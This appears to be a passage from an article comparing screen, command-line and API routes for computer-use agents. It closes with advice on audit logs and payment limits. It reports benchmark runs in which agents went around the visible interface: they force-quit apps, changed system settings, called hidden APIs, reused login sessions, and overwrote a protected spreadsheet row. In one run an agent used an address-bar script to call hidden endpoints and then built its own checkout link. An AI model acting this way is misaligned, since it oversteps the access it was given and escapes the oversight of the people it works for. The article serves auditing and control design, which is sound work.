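For three of the four models, the web and terminal agents succeeded about equally often. The web agents cost two to eight times as much, largely because the model had to process long descriptions of each page as well as screenshots. On ERPNext alone, two models did better in the browser and two did better in the terminal. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 81.6% of tasks in the browser and 76.8% in the terminal, but using the browser cost $6.49 per task instead of $0.72.

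A cautious supervisor would want to limit an agent to a fixed list of operations, but the tool agents that worked this way did poorly, mainly because their lists lacked operations the tasks required. With 93 tools on ServiceNow's own platform, they completed less than a fifth of tasks, while seven general-purpose tools on ERPNext were enough for 56% to 69%. This is less of a problem for a company with one well-defined task, which can write only the two operations it needs.

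Coverage also explains much of the result in *GUI vs. CLI*, which used 440 matched tasks in 18 desktop applications. The best screen agent passed 59.1%. The best agent limited to ready-made commands passed 48.2% but took less than half as long. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions checked in the tasks. After the researchers added commands to fill the gaps, the command-line agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. They used the scoring checks to decide what to add, so 69.3% is an upper limit and customers should not expect to match it.

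*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports a much larger advantage for commands on phones, where command-line agents beat screen agents by 27 to 47 percentage points and used about half as many steps. But the researchers chose the 45 tasks to suit the command line, and the two groups of agents ran on different models.

The cleanest test of the interface itself is in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), which used software written for tasks such as moving through a 3D building and marking objects in a video. The same model had the same operations available through a screen and through a text API. It scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher with the screen on two of the tasks, and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the other two. This suggests that clicking is no longer much of a handicap, although software built for an agent is probably easier to use than a twenty-year-old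 accounting program.

These experiments measured success, and some also measured cost, time or the number of steps, but none measured auditability. The argument that API work is easier to audit is still strong, but it rests on what the records contain. Nobody has tested whether an accountant given an API log finds more mistakes than one given a screen recording.

### When an agent has both routes

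Giving an agent both routes can help it finish more tasks. In *MCPWorld* (2025), agents with both completed 75.1% of tasks, compared with 70.7% for the screen alone and 53.2% for tools alone. But on tasks of five to ten steps, adding the tools lowered the success rate.

A company can't assume that an agent will choose the route the company prefers. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which even strong models used their available tools on only 36.3% of tasks. Agents with access to a terminal or a browser's hidden functions can do the opposite and abandon the screen when clicking gets difficult.

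*OSWorld 2.0* has the best figures on this. Its researchers examined 108 runs by GPT-5.5 and 108 by Claude Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them, and in 14% they read hidden information from the browser or an application's database. The bypasses were of several kinds, and one run could include more than one:

| What the agent did | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
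| Changed the computer's system settings or environment | 6 | 35 |
| Force-quit applications | 11 | 12 |
| Changed an application's internal data directly | 6 | 1 |
| Called hidden APIs | 6 | 3 |
| Reused the login session to act | 7 | 5 |
| Any of these | 27 | 45 |

Most of Opus 4.7's cases were changes to the computer itself. Calls to hidden APIs, which are more worrying for payments, occurred in only nine of the 216 runs. But the runs used test tasks, and even a small share of such calls would matter if the agent paid suppliers every day.

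In the hotel booking where GPT-5.5 used a website's internal API, the agent first ran into a moving pop-up that it couldn't close. It typed a short script into the browser's address bar to read the site's code, found hidden addresses there, and called one of them using the browser's logged-in session. It then opened a checkout page through an address it had written itself, which included the hotel, room, dates and price, and it received full marks on the benchmark.

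The agent did all of this through the keyboard, so a rule that allowed only clicks and keystrokes wouldn't have stopped it. Even TaskVM's visibility test might have missed some of what the agent read, because the agent had displayed the site's code on the page. A company that wants an agent to work only through the graphical interface therefore also has to block scripts in the address bar, developer tools, terminals and direct access to data files.

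Some shortcuts are milder. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) notes that agents often type long web addresses or commands where people would click through the interface. This is usually harmless, but it could make the agent skip a page with a notice on it.

Bypassing the program can also damage data that the program would have protected. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible program and left the protected contents unchanged, though it missed one approval. This is only one task, but people who favour the screen worry about this kind of mistake.

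Newer models may rely on scripts even more. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents inspect existing applications and build copies of them, Claude Opus 5 ran almost three times as many terminal commands as Opus 4.8. Building software involves a terminal, so the increase doesn't mean that Opus 5 was avoiding controls. But Opus 5 also used the terminal to operate the screen. One script opened eight menus and took screenshots of them. A log that recorded only uses of the agent's dedicated clicking tool would have missed those clicks.

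### What the log must cover

A screen recording can miss everything a script does. Suppose the accounting program keeps its data in a file on the same machine and the agent has a terminal. If the Pay window freezes, the agent might write a script that marks invoice 2087 as paid in the file, even though no money has left the bank. The recording would show only a terminal window for a few seconds. The accounting program's log might not show the change either, because the program didn't make it.

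To reconstruct this, the log would need entries like these:

```
Task T-0917
10:42:09  CLICK    "Pay" in window "Unpaid Invoices"
10:42:24  SCREEN   Window not responding (0917-18.png)
10:42:31  COMMAND  python fix.py  [full script and output saved]
10:42:32  FILE     ledger.db changed by python,
                   not by the accounting program
```

The last line matters most, and the agent's clicking tool couldn't produce it. The company needs the operating system to record which program changes each important file, and a network log to record requests the agent sends without using a page's buttons. The record of each command should include the full text of any script it runs, because a name like "fix.py" doesn't show what the script did, and the agent may delete the file afterwards.

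Recording actions where they reach the computer is safer than relying on the agent's account of them. *EchoPath* (2026) does this for clicks and keystrokes by putting a recorder between the agent and the desktop controls. The recorder also saves the screen size, pointer position and scaling. The paper explains that agents' own logs and reasoning traces aren't stable enough for replaying their work. But if an agent types "python fix.py", a recorder on the mouse and keyboard would log only the typing, not what the script did.

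These extra text entries take up little space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a thousand steps take up about half a megabyte as text references, but hundreds of megabytes or more as full screenshots. The company therefore has room to log every command, file change and request.

The same rules should apply whether an agent uses an API or the screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends one layer of policy and record-keeping for both API calls and screen actions. If a payment above £1,000 needs approval through the API but not through the screen, an agent blocked at the API may make the payment through the screen without approval. The bank or the accounting program is a good place to set such a limit, because payments by either route pass through it.

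### Choosing a route for the supplier payment

The same review recommends using structured calls where their meaning and permissions are adequate, and the screen otherwise. A scripted bot is an option between the two. The small company can choose a route separately for reading the letter, changing the bank details and paying the invoice.

1. **Use an API if its permissions are suitable.** It should let the company allow changes to bank details without also allowing payments. If the API offers only a key to everything, the company should put a program with a short list of operations in front of it, or treat the API as unavailable. The company's present accounting program has no API, so it has to go on to the next step.

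2. **Use a scripted bot if the screen is stable and the input is structured.** The supplier and payment forms rarely change, so a bot can fill them in once somebody has checked the details. An agent can help write the script, and a person can read it before it runs. Bai and colleagues describe ActionEngine, a system that turns repeated work on the screen into programs, which cut the cost of a task from $0.71 to $0.06 and the time from about 238 seconds to 118.

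3. **Use an agent where neither will do.** Letters from suppliers vary too much for a script, so an agent can read them, with no access to the accounting program. If the forms also varied from case to case, the company might need an agent to fill them in. That agent should have its own login and only the visible controls.

4. **Set limits according to the harm a mistake could cause.** These should be the same whichever route the company chooses.

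| Possible mistake | Likely harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the wrong supplier's record | None if nothing changes | None |
| Saving a wrong phone number | Easy to correct, unless someone uses it to confirm new bank details | Spot checks, and no changes to the numbers used for those calls |
| Paying a regular supplier twice | The money probably comes back, but late | A cap on total payments |
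| Paying a new account | The money may never come back | A person checks the account and posts the payment |

The cap on total payments depends on how often somebody reconciles the accounts. Suppose the company could manage for a few weeks without £20,000 that had gone to the wrong suppliers. If it compares the ledger with the bank statement every day, it can let the software pay up to £20,000 a day, but if it compares them only on Fridays, the cap has to be £20,000 a week.

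For Hallam Timber, this leads to the division of work suggested earlier, in which an agent reads the letter, a clerk confirms the details with the supplier, and a bot then enters them. The bot would also prepare the payment for invoice 2087, but the clerk would click Post because the account is new. The company should reconsider this arrangement if the vendor adds an API or redesigns the forms, or if the bot starts to fail more often.
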